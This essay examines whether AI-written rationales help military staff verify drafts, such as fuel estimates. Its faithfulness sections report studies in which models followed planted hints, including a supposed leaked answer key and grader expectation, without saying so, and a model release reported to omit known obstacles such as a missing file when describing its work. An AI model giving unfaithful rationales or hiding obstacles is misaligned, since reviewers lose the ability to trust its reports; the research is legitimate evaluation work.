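In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. "False trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3% when people saw only the answer and 41 to 44% in the other groups. These results are more favorable to explanations than the paper's conclusion, which is that rationales and traces persuade people without informing them and that only arguments on both sides really help.

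The experiment was also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 58.0% is about four judgements. The lower figure for two-sided arguments is promising, but it reflects a difference of only about seven judgements.

Before each problem, participants said whether they could solve it. When they thought they might solve it with more time, they judged 47.4% of answers correctly when shown only the answer, which is no better than guessing. Explanations raised this to between 52% and 64%, and two-sided arguments helped most. When participants didn't know how to solve the problem, explanations raised their accuracy from 46.7% to between 51% and 59%. Those who said they already knew the answer did no better with an explanation than without one. These groups are even smaller, but it makes sense that people who can't check an answer themselves would gain something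 from seeing the working.

Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided rationales as helpful 83% of the time and the reasoning traces 56.5% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer in 87% of cases and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer in 36% of cases and 67% of their judgements were correct. Participants apparently took a confusing trace as a sign that something was wrong. If so, clearer prose could remove that warning while leaving the error in place, and officers' liking for a drafting tool's explanations may be a poor reason for staffs to choose it.

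Knowing the subject gives some protection against misleading explanations. Digital Health Insights describes a dermatology study in which clinicians mostly resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement, and used them to question their own reasoning. The same explanations were convincing enough to fool someone without clinical knowledge. The clinicians were more accurate with the AI overall, though the explanations weren't an especially good format for improving their diagnoses. The tutors in *AI Knows Best?* seem to have been less resistant to written explanations.

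### Measuring error verifiability

In *Justified or Just Convincing*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a score, called error verifiability, for how well a rationale lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater (a person or another language model) judges each answer without the rationale, and a rater then judges it with the rationale. The answers fall into four groups, based on whether the answer is right and whether the first judgement was correct. The score is the share of judgements made with the rationale that are correct in each group, averaged across the four groups.

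The table shows results for two models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. OLMo2-7B is a small open model, and DeepSeek-V3 is a much larger one.

| Answer | Judgement without the rationale | What a good rationale does | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | Exposes the error | 0.469 | 0.073 |
| Wrong | Rejected | Leaves the error visible | 0.723 | 0.263 |
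| Right | Rejected | Shows that the answer is right | 0.886 | 0.950 |
| Right | Accepted | Confirms it | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| Score | | | 0.760 | 0.569 |

All four cells count equally, however many answers fall into each. Even if a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer without reading it scores 1 in the two cells with right answers and 0 in the two with wrong ones. That averages 0.5, the same as a rater who flips a coin. The cells are also split by whether the rater judged the answer correctly without help, which stops a rationale from getting credit for answers that were easy to judge anyway.

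Human judgements are expensive, so Zhu and colleagues mostly used three small language models as raters. To check whether the models' judgements resembled people's, they also recruited 19 students who had passed a test of spotting errors in mathematical solutions. The students judged answers to competition-level problems without paper or a calculator, eight with only the answer and eight with the rationale as well. They were correct 83.6% of the time without rationales and 80.9% with them. If every student finished, that is 127 correct judgements out of 152 without rationales and 123 with them, a difference too small to show whether the rationales did any harm. The results do suggest that the rationales did little to help people who could work out the answers themselves.

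The language models gained much more. When they had to answer without reasoning first, their accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% with a rationale. Their agreement with the students on the answers with rationales was moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the scores in the table are only indirect evidence about people.

#### Why more accurate models scored lower

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models mostly had lower scores, and the drop came mainly from the two categories in which the model's answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 solved 95.9% of the word problems, compared with 75.4% for OLMo2-7B, but raters who had first accepted one of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers almost never changed their minds after reading its rationale.

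Some of this is probably because the better models made so few mistakes. Each test had 200 questions, and DeepSeek-V3 got about eight of the word problems and only three of the competition problems wrong, so those scores rest on very few answers. A question that a strong model gets wrong is also likely to be unusually hard or badly worded, and errors on such questions might be hard to spot whatever the rationale contained.

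The general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test are better evidence, because DeepSeek-V3 got about 33 of them wrong. Its rationales exposed 5% of the errors that raters had accepted at first, compared with 48% for OLMo2-7B. But accuracy doesn't determine how visible a model's errors are. Llama 4 Maverick solved 90.3% of the competition problems and had the highest score of the seven models on them, 0.833. On the general-knowledge questions, Qwen3 and Grok 4 were almost equally accurate, at about 71%, but scored 0.639 and 0.539. All seven models are more than a year old, and current ones may differ.

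If the pattern holds for current models, a better model makes fewer errors, but checking its rationale also finds a smaller share of them. Both changes make checking less worthwhile under the cost formula, so a staff that upgrades its model may sensibly check less and then be badly surprised by the errors that remain.

#### What raised the score and what didn't

Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through post-training, the stages after initial training that teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. They conclude that post-training greatly improved accuracy but barely improved error verifiability, though their detailed results are more mixed. The verifiability score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from the initial to the final version in all eight comparisons they report. But most of the gain came from raters recognising right answers. In all eight comparisons, raters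 got worse at rejecting wrong answers that they would have rejected without the rationale.

Training the model on people's preferences between answers seems to have been particularly unhelpful. Before this stage, one model's rationales exposed 72% of the errors that raters had first accepted on the word problems. Afterwards, they exposed 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made all the rationales more fluent, including the wrong ones. This fits with what happened when people in the engineering-exam study read a confusing trace.

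The team also tried rewriting rationales as numbered steps, in formal language, or more briefly. On the word problems, all three rewrites lowered the score for every model, and on the competition problems the effects were small and mixed. The rewrites were meant to reduce the reader's effort, but the raters were language models, which don't get tired or skip long paragraphs. The test could therefore measure a change in the detection rate but not in the verification cost, so it doesn't show that clear formatting is useless to people.

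Making the least confident answers sound uncertain also helped little. Gains were usually below 0.02 because the models' confidence often didn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Hedging every answer worked about as well as hedging selected ones.

Two methods did help. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers and rewrote the rationale to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08, but it didn't help reliably with factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim in the rationale and marked the ones that were false or that it couldn't verify, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. With one model, the rationales for general-knowledge questions exposed 51% of the errors that raters had first accepted, up from 29%.

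Both methods add information missing from the original rationale. The second has the same weakness as the blue line in the maze experiments, since it needs software that can already locate the errors. It also depends on a checker with access to the facts. A stronger model may contain more historical information than a weaker one, but neither has this morning's fuel figure for a battalion unless it can read the battalion's report.

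### When the AI recommends rejecting something

The experiments so far used questions with known answers, but staffs also have to judge which plans deserve further work. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a similar kind of screening in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They had 228 evaluators make 3,002 decisions on 48 innovation proposals. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the recommendation with a rationale.

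Evaluators did better with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Adding rationales made people follow the AI more but didn't improve their decisions further. The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection, and there was some evidence that rationales led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the research as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who read rationales rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have kept, and they overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. The rationales added no value in either version, but they cancelled the benefit of the recommendations only in the newer one.

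The rationales probably had little effect on overall agreement. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research, evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54% when they worked alone. The rationales seem to have mainly affected which recommendations people followed. The benchmark was the opinion of four experts, who could have been wrong about an unusual proposal.

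This matters for courses of action because a mistaken rejection is hard to discover later. A bad plan fails visibly once the staff adopts it, but if a model persuades the staff to drop a good plan early, nobody finds out what it would have achieved.

### When a faster check costs more

In the earlier example, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a wrong answer wastes 300 minutes, and redoing the task takes 60. A ten-minute check that finds 90% of errors brings the average time lost to 26.8 minutes.

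Suppose the reviewer reads a rationale instead, which takes 5 minutes and finds 40% of errors, about the rate in the CSIRO study. The average cost is then

5 + (0.2 × 0.6 × 300) + (0.2 × 0.4 × 60) = 45.8 minutes.

Reading the rationale takes half as long as the ten-minute check, but the total is 19 minutes higher. It is still better than accepting the answer unread, for which the total is 60 minutes. Even if reading the rationale took no time, the total would be 40.8 minutes, which is still higher than with the ten-minute check. A five-minute check would have to find about 80% of errors to match the ten-minute one.

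The 90% figure may be too high, since people with the full article in the CSIRO study caught only about 74% of the wrong answers. The next table uses that study's detection rates instead. It assumes checking against the full source takes ten minutes and shortens the other two checks in proportion to the times Irons and colleagues measured. The last column adds the work of redoing right answers that the reviewer rejected, which the original formula leaves out.

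| Check | Minutes | Errors caught | Average cost | With right answers redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full source | 10 | 74% | 34.5 | 38.8 |
| Retrieved passages | 7.2 | 81% | 28.3 | 36.0 |
| Rationale | 5.5 | 40% | 46.3 | 47.3 |

Checking with the rationale is fastest, but it has the highest total time in both columns. Checking with the passages has the lowest, though its advantage over the full source shrinks from about six minutes to three when the time spent redoing sound work is included.

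## Rationales that do not show how the model reached its answer

Suppose an officer asks a model which of two routes a supply convoy should take, and mentions that the commander prefers the northern one. The model recommends the northern route, explaining that it is shorter and has stronger bridges, both of which are true. But if the model would have recommended the southern route without the remark, then the remark determined the answer and the rationale omitted it.

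A faithful rationale names what determined the model's answer. The rationale for the northern route is plausible and accurate but unfaithful. The officer could discover this only by asking again without mentioning the commander and seeing whether the answer changed. Reading the rationale more carefully, or even measuring the routes and inspecting the bridges, would not reveal it.

### Testing with planted hints

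Researchers usually test for unfaithful explanations by asking a model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed models' answers to a set of hard reasoning questions, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues edited the written reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a mistake into a step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Answers depended on the reasoning much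 more in some tasks than in others, so a good result on one kind of question is weak evidence about another.

Those studies came before reasoning models, which are trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete.

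Asking the model directly may not help either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models reported seeing no hints in a question but gave the answer that a hint suggested.

### Rates for newer models

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer.

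The five written hints changed 10,276 answers, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4 read the traces and judged that the reasoning openly depended on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and wasn't clearly higher for larger models. Young's second method searched for telltale words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

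| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags on the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
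| Someone took this from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's judgement, the models were worst at acknowledging their own earlier answers and the opinions of experts. These are also the hints most like the material in a staff's prompts. A model that updates a running estimate usually sees yesterday's conclusion, and it may also see what the commander prefers. (Yesterday's conclusion can be good evidence, of course, while Young's hints always pointed to a wrong answer.)

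The two methods' results differ most for the professor. Nearly every trace seems to have mentioned the professor, but in almost half of them Claude didn't think the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. The model might note the opinion, argue from the science, and still reach the professor's answer. A reader of the trace would at least know that the opinion was there.

Some of the unacknowledged cases may not be failures, because adding any sentence to a prompt can change a few answers, and some of these will match the hint by luck. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed just 186 answers. If luck also accounted for 186 of the 650 changes in the first row, and none of those traces mentioned the hint, the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. That would still be the lowest rate in Claude's column if the other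 rows were corrected the same way.

The rates also depend on how researchers run the test. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and thinks the difference probably comes from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young did not test any of the models on GenAI.mil.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that hint tests measure the wrong thing because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look harder at one option and find good arguments for it, which might then determine its answer. An explanation that gave only those arguments would describe them accurately but leave out the hint. A reviewer would still want to know about the hint, because the answer would have been different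 without it.

In real work nobody plants the hints, and what influenced a model's answer can be harder to guess. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models trusted a source more when its methods sounded rigorous, but impossible statistics hardly changed their trust. In all four models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of sources with valid ones. If a drafting model has the same weakness, its rationale may call a supply report reliable because it is well written.

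### What reaches the officer

An officer usually reads the model's answer and the rationale in it, not the reasoning trace. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of traces and no answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also covers 12 open-weight models, breaks down 10,506 such cases by where the hint appeared. It was only in the trace in 55.4% of them, only in the answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining cases, about 32%.

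Young's conclusion that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement is stronger than these numbers support. The prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask for reasons, so a model that replied with a single letter would count as leaving out the hint. An officer who asked for a full rationale might get a more complete one, but this experiment can't show how much more complete.

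Giving reviewers the trace would recover much of what the answers leave out, but would also give them much more to read. For one multiple-choice question, the median trace ran from 827 to 3,818 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 600 to 2,900 words, depending on the model. A trace at the upper end of that range would take over ten minutes to read. Searching a trace for "commander" takes seconds, but only helps a reviewer who already suspects that the commander's preference mattered.

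### Missing data that the draft does not mention

A rationale can also leave out something that prevented the model from doing the work properly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* covers two models released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In two tests, they failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The summary in OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other alignment tests.

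These tests didn't involve staff estimates, but the same failure would be serious in one. Suppose a model can't open the brigade's latest LOGSTAT, so it takes the fuel figure from yesterday's report and writes, "The brigade has 180,000 gallons of fuel." The reviewer can't tell this assumption from the statements based on good data. If the draft had mentioned that the model couldn't open the latest report, the reviewer would have known to call the battalions about fuel first.

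A reviewer who tries to open the LOGSTAT will quickly find either that the file is missing for them too or that the numbers don't match. The omission is therefore most harmful when the reviewer reads only the rationale.

Models may also try to answer when the information they need doesn't exist. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions that lacked a necessary premise. Most of the models wrote early in their traces that the question might have no solution, but they rarely declined to answer. Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones may decline more often. Still, a firm number in a draft doesn't show that the model had the information needed to calculate it.

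The improvement in Codex suggests that staffs should tell a drafting model to list every source it couldn't open. An automatic log of the files the model opened would be safer, because it wouldn't depend on the model's account.

### Using a rationale as proof or as testimony

How much an unfaithful rationale matters depends on what the reviewer uses it for. Here are two sentences from an imaginary estimate:

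- "The convoy needs 24 fuel trucks, because it has to carry 60,000 gallons and each truck holds 2,500."
- "The northern route is better, because its shorter distance outweighs its greater exposure to enemy artillery."

Suppose the model copied the number 24 from an old order and added the division afterwards. The rationale about the trucks is then unfaithful, but it is still a good proof. The reviewer can look up the load and the capacity of a truck, divide, and get 24 regardless of where the model got the number, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Fok and Weld would count the rationale as an explanation that allows verification.

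A bad step in a proof is also visible to anyone who checks it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which models took blatantly illogical shortcuts without any planted hint. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its own solutions in which people had confirmed such a shortcut. It also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions, so a reviewer who used a model this way would still have to check each flag.

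For some questions, the proof can be faithful by design. Young describes a method from Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into code and a computer runs the code to get the answer, so the code shows how the answer was produced. Young points out that this doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be translated into code.

The sentence about the northern route is one of these. A reviewer can measure the distance and find out which stretches of road the enemy's guns can reach, but no calculation shows which consideration matters more. Anyone who accepts the sentence is trusting its account that the model compared the two and found distance more important. If the commander's preference determined the model's answer, that account is false, even though the facts about distance and artillery are true. The commander may then mistake their own opinion for independent support.

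A reviewer could ignore the model's conclusion and weigh distance against exposure personally, using the rationale as a list of things to consider. The rationale would then do little harm unless it left out something important, but checking the judgement would take nearly as much work as making it. To save much time, the reviewer has to give the model's opinion some weight, and then it matters how the model reached that opinion.

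Checking a proof doesn't entirely rule out this problem, because someone had to choose the proof's assumptions. Suppose an attack could reasonably use anywhere from 50,000 to 80,000 gallons of fuel a day. The brigade's 180,000 gallons would then last between 54 and 86 hours. If the prompt states that the commander's plan needs 72 hours of fuel, the model might assume 60,000 gallons a day, which gives exactly 72 hours. The division is correct and the assumption is reasonable, so both would pass a check. The reviewer would have to identify other equally reasonable assumptions and check whether the fuel would still last 72 hours under them.

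Human officers also give reasons other than the ones that led to their decisions. A staff can test a model for this more easily than it can test a colleague, by running the same request again without the commander's preference, or with the opposite one. If the recommendation follows the preference each time, the rationale about distance and artillery deserves very little weight. The staff would need to run each version several times, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The test would also miss any influence the staff didn't suspect.

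## Checking logistics estimates against planning factors and consumption data

The estimate that 180,000 gallons of fuel would last a brigade 72 hours was based on consumption of 60,000 gallons a day. A reviewer can test that number against a planning factor, which is an approved rate for forecasting need. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) estimates that an armoured brigade burns about 117,700 gallons a day, a brigade with wheeled Stryker vehicles 39,200, and an infantry brigade 29,500. At those rates, 180,000 gallons would last 37, 110 or 147 hours. None of these is close to 72, so a reviewer with the guide open would know within a minute or two to ask where the 60,000 came from.

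The guide describes these totals as a starting point only. For a particular attack, a logistics officer builds the estimate up from the vehicles.

### Building a fuel estimate

The formula in Johnson and Coryell (2016), in *Logistics forecasting and estimates in the brigade combat team*, is the number of vehicles, times the gallons each burns per hour, times the hours it runs. Their example is a company of 14 Bradleys, which are armoured vehicles that carry infantry. The Bradleys idle for 16 hours and drive over rugged ground for eight:

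14 × 1.4 × 16 = about 314 gallons

14 × 18 × 8 = 2,016 gallons

The company needs about 2,330 gallons for the day, and it burns 87% of that in the eight hours of driving. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how long the vehicles will move, which depends on the plan of attack.

A battalion has several types of vehicle, so the officer repeats the calculation for each type. The battalion below is invented, but the rates, in gallons per hour, come from the Army's guide. Each vehicle idles for ten hours, drives cross-country for six and on roads for two, and has its engine off for the other six.

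| Vehicle | Number | Idling (10 hours) | Cross-country (6 hours) | Roads (2 hours) | Gallons a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 tank | 28 | 17.3 | 56.6 | 44.6 | 16,850 |
| M2 or M3 Bradley | 16 | 1.4 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 2,227 |
| M113 troop carrier | 12 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 1,090 |
| M88 recovery vehicle | 4 | 2.0 | 42.0 | 31.0 | 1,336 |
| Total | 60 | | | | 21,503 |

For one tank, the sum is (17.3 × 10) + (56.6 × 6) + (44.6 × 2), or about 602 gallons. The 28 tanks burn 78% of the battalion's fuel. The battalion's total is within 4% of the guide's figure of 20,673 gallons for a tank-heavy battalion of this kind. The close match is partly luck, because the example leaves out the battalion's trucks.

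The next step is to count the fuel. Suppose the vehicles have 24,000 gallons in their own tanks and the battalion has eight full fuel trucks that carry 2,500 gallons each. That makes 44,000 gallons, enough for 49 hours if the battalion runs completely dry. (A real staff would subtract a reserve.)

The battalion needs about 64,500 gallons to attack for 72 hours, so someone has to deliver another 20,500. Four 5,000-gallon tankers would fall just short, so it takes five loads. The guide normally assumes that 75% of trucks are available on a given day, so a transport unit would need seven tankers to count on sending five at once. It allows 87% only for an all-out effort of less than 30 days. The number of tankers also depends on distance, because the guide assumes one round trip a day for a haul of about 90 miles and two for a haul of about 20.

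### Where the rates come from

The Army's Planning Data Branch, a small office of analysts, develops the planning factors. *Operational Logistics Planner for a Leaner, More Capable Expeditionary Army* (Reith, Van Drew and Hines, 2016), written by three of its staff, describes the process. The branch collects supply records from current operations, looks for gaps and absurd values, such as a pair of boots that weighs 50 pounds, and tests how sensitive the results are to the data. The Army's logistics staff then approves the factors every year.

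For fuel, the branch also needs a usage profile for each type of vehicle, which is an estimate of how many hours it idles each day, how many hours and kilometres it travels, and how much of that travel is on main roads, on minor roads and cross-country. A published daily total therefore includes an assumption about cross-country hours. A reviewer who compares a draft with that total is partly comparing the plan for this attack with a typical day.

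Some factors are less reliable than they look. When the branch has no data on a new piece of equipment, it uses data from a similar one until it gets better data. According to Schwartz, McConnell and Parlier (2019), in *How Data Analytics Will Improve Logistics Planning*, there was also almost no data on how climate changes the need for supplies other than water. A planner can guess that vehicles need more maintenance in a jungle than in a desert, or the reverse, but the tools of the time couldn't quantify the difference.

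Planning factors also go out of date. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Updated Fuel Consumption Factors for Marine Corps Aircraft and Ground Equipment* (2026) announced replacements for rates that a study had last verified in 2010. The Marines had since bought new equipment and retired some of the old, but planners kept using the 2010 tables as a main reference for all kinds of fuel planning. A reviewer in 2025 could have confirmed that the rate in a draft matched the approved table, and the rate could still have been wrong.

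Old rates are a particular risk with language models. The Marine Corps put its new figures on internal sites, so a model trained only on public text will probably produce the old ones. In 1994 the Army declared the planning data in its 1987 staff manuals obsolete, but training material that uses the old tables is still easy to find online. That material lists 10.8 gallons an hour for an idling tank, compared with 17.3 in the current guide.

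### What the Army's forecasting tools compute

An officer can look up the rates and multiply by hand, or use one of several tools. *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* (Barron, 2025) compares the main ones. Barron trains logistics officers at the National Training Center in California, where brigades practise large battles. *Data-Centric Command and Control* (McLachlan, 2026) describes the newest tool, Mercury, from a division logistics officer's point of view.

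| Tool | What it computes | Main weakness for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tables in the *Staff Reference Guide* | Nothing; the user multiplies the published rates | Dates from 2020, and some of its data comes from obsolete manuals |
| QLET, a spreadsheet | A quick forecast for a standard unit, at minimum, average or maximum consumption | Assumes that the unit has all its equipment and that all of it is running |
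| OPLOG Planner, a program | Weight and pallets of each kind of supply, for forces that the user puts together | May lack the detail that a brigade or battalion needs |
| Mercury, a web-based tool | A forecast for a unit's actual people, vehicles and weapons, down to company level | Someone has to type in the unit's data, and it goes out of date quickly |

QLET and OPLOG Planner use the same approved factors. If a draft agrees with either tool, the model probably used current rates and multiplied correctly. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the inputs were right, because the reviewer may have typed the draft's own vehicle count into the tool.

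Mercury can produce a tailored estimate in minutes, but McLachlan complains that entering the data is laborious and prone to error, and that a unit with 90% of its equipment working in the morning may have 70% by nightfall. For the battalion above, if the losses fell evenly across all vehicle types, that change would cut a day's fuel requirement from about 19,400 gallons to 15,100. McLachlan wants the Army to connect Mercury to its readiness and supply databases so that the data updates automatically. That would remove the typing errors but not the errors in the reports that feed the databases.

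These tools were also designed to forecast need, not to test whether supplies can get through. Schwartz and colleagues found that neither OPLOG Planner nor an older workbook could show where deliveries would back up or what would happen if the enemy destroyed a supply point. A tool could confirm the battalion's need for 64,500 gallons without showing whether five tankers could reach the unit.

### Checking a draft in three passes

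Suppose a language model drafts the battalion's estimate, which shows enough fuel for 49 hours. A reviewer can check the arithmetic, then the planning factors, then the inputs.

Checking the arithmetic means repeating 12 short multiplications, adding the results and dividing the stock by the total, which takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet. It takes even less time if the model used software to compute the figures, and Johansson and Riihonen argue that a language model in logistics would need to work with other tools anyway.

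To check the factors, the reviewer compares the 12 rates with the table and confirms that the table is still current. The reviewer also has to make sure that the model used the right row, since the cross-country and road rates for the same tank differ by 12 gallons an hour.

The inputs take longest to check. The maintenance section knows how many tanks are running, though its count may be from that morning. The operations section knows how far the plan expects them to drive. Only the companies know how much fuel they have, so the reviewer may have to call each one.

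Here are invented but plausible times, in minutes, for a staff officer doing the estimate by hand and a reviewer checking a draft.

| Part of the estimate | Do it by hand | Check a draft that gives only the answer | Check a draft that shows its working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Factors | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Inputs | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 90 | 90 | 68 |

If the draft gives only the answer, the reviewer has to rebuild the whole estimate, and the cost ratio is 1. If it shows the working, the ratio falls to 0.2 for the arithmetic and 0.33 for the factors, but stays at 1 for the inputs, because the reviewer has to make the same calls as someone starting from nothing. The overall ratio is 0.76, so even a perfectly clear rationale saves less than a quarter of the time.

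A rationale helps a little with checking the inputs. If it mentions six hours of cross-country driving, the reviewer knows what to ask the operations section, and an officer there who has just written the plan may be able to answer in two minutes. A link to the latest LOGSTAT would show whether the model copied the fuel figure correctly, though the company's own count could still be wrong.

#### Which errors matter most

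The next table shows how different errors would change the battalion's estimate. Each row matches the original example apart from the error.

| What is wrong with the draft | Hours of fuel in the draft | Correct hours | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves the M113s out of the total | 52 | 49 | Arithmetic |
| It uses the old idling rate for tanks | 54 | 49 | Factors |
| The vehicles will drive cross-country for ten hours and idle for six | 49 | 38 | Inputs |
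| Eight of the 28 tanks are not running | 49 | 63 | Inputs |
| It counts the fuel in the trucks but not in the vehicles | 22 | 49 | Inputs |

Leaving out 12 M113s changes the endurance estimate by less than three hours, because M113s burn little fuel. Four more hours of cross-country driving reduce the battalion's endurance by more than 11 hours. Each hour the battalion drives cross-country instead of idling burns an extra 1,640 gallons, about two-thirds of a fuel truck's load.

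The eight broken tanks make the estimate too low, so the staff may reject a plan that the battalion could have supported, or send tankers along a dangerous road with fuel that nobody needs. The 63-hour figure also depends on the battalion being able to use the fuel inside the broken tanks.

Arithmetic errors can be much bigger than the one in the table. If the model misplaced a decimal point and wrote 1,685 gallons for the tanks, the draft would show almost seven days of fuel. But the daily total would be about 6,300 gallons, and anyone who compared it with the guide's 20,673 would see that something was wrong. The wrong inputs don't stand out like this. With only 20 tanks running, the correct total is about 16,700 gallons, and the guide's figure for a similar battalion with more infantry and fewer tanks is 15,671. A reviewer could easily find either number reasonable.

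This is a problem for any rule that tells reviewers to spend a fixed time on a draft. In ten minutes, a reviewer can check the arithmetic and factors and feel that the check was thorough, when a single call about cross-country hours might have been more useful. Staffs shouldn't skip the arithmetic, since it takes so little time, but a reviewer who has time for only one call should probably ask about the tanks. They burn most of the fuel, and how many are running and how far they will drive can each change the estimate by ten hours or more.

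### Why the supply reports are unreliable

Much of the input comes from logistics status reports (LOGSTATs), which units at the Army's training centres constantly struggle to submit accurately and on time, according to Barron. A platoon that runs out of time to count its supplies reports "No change". Other reports arrive late or not at all because a headquarters is moving or the network is down. When leaders order their units to do better, the reports are more punctual but still largely inaccurate.

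Barron thinks the main problem is that units don't clearly understand what to report. For example, a combined arms battalion, which has both tanks and infantry, holds more than 24,000 gallons of fuel in its vehicles just after refuelling. If the battalion counts that fuel as used because it has left the fuel trucks, the brigade will greatly underestimate how far the battalion can travel. This is the mistake in the last row of the table above. The company would have reported the fuel correctly by its own definition, and the model would have copied the figure correctly.

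Colour codes have the same problem. Units have typically reported amber when their supplies fell below 90% and red at 70%, and a red report can set off an emergency delivery. Barron would like units to use more of their supplies before reporting amber or red. A model given "fuel: red" can't convert it into gallons without the unit's thresholds and the amount the unit counts as 100%.

Staffs often add up the reports and pass them on without analysis. In Barron's example, each of a brigade's three combined arms battalions asks for 5,000 gallons of fuel that it has no room to store, so the brigade asks its division for more than 15,000 gallons. The division sends four large tankers with eight soldiers, and each battalion's support company sends an extra fuel truck with two soldiers. In total, seven trucks and 14 soldiers make unnecessary trips. A battalion logistics officer could have prevented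 this by calling the companies when their reports didn't match the forecast.

If a language model had drafted the brigade's request, it could have added the three figures correctly, linked each one to the right report, and explained the total clearly and faithfully. An officer who opened all three reports would have found the same numbers as in the draft, because the error, as with the full-stocks assumption, was in the source.

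The reviewer can still catch some bad reports without calling anyone, by comparing them with other numbers:

- A unit can't hold more fuel than its vehicles and trucks have room for.
- A company that has gone from 100% to 15% without moving has probably made a mistake, and so has one that reports "No change" after driving all day.
- Yesterday's stock, plus deliveries, minus today's stock should roughly equal the fuel that the forecast expected the unit to burn.

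These comparisons take minutes, and software could make them before the reviewer sees the draft. They would catch the 5,000 gallons that don't fit but miss other errors, such as a company guessing 4,000 gallons when it had 3,000. They are best for choosing which units to call.

The last comparison also tests the forecast itself. Barron recommends that staffs keep checking their forecasts against the previous 24 hours of actual consumption and change the planning factors if they are repeatedly wrong. Johnson and Coryell warn that past consumption is useful only once an operation has settled down. Even a good record of a battalion's fuel use during a week of defending is little help in predicting how much it will burn when it attacks.

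Human staffs also submit estimates that nobody has thought about. Johnson and Coryell report that many brigades at the National Training Center sent automated requests with no analysis and relied on higher headquarters to push standard quantities of supplies. In fiscal year 2015, trucks there hauled back 59,800 gallons of water from units that hadn't needed it. A model's draft with the rates and hours written out would be easier to check than a copy of yesterday's request, even if both were wrong.

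### Tests of AI on logistics planning

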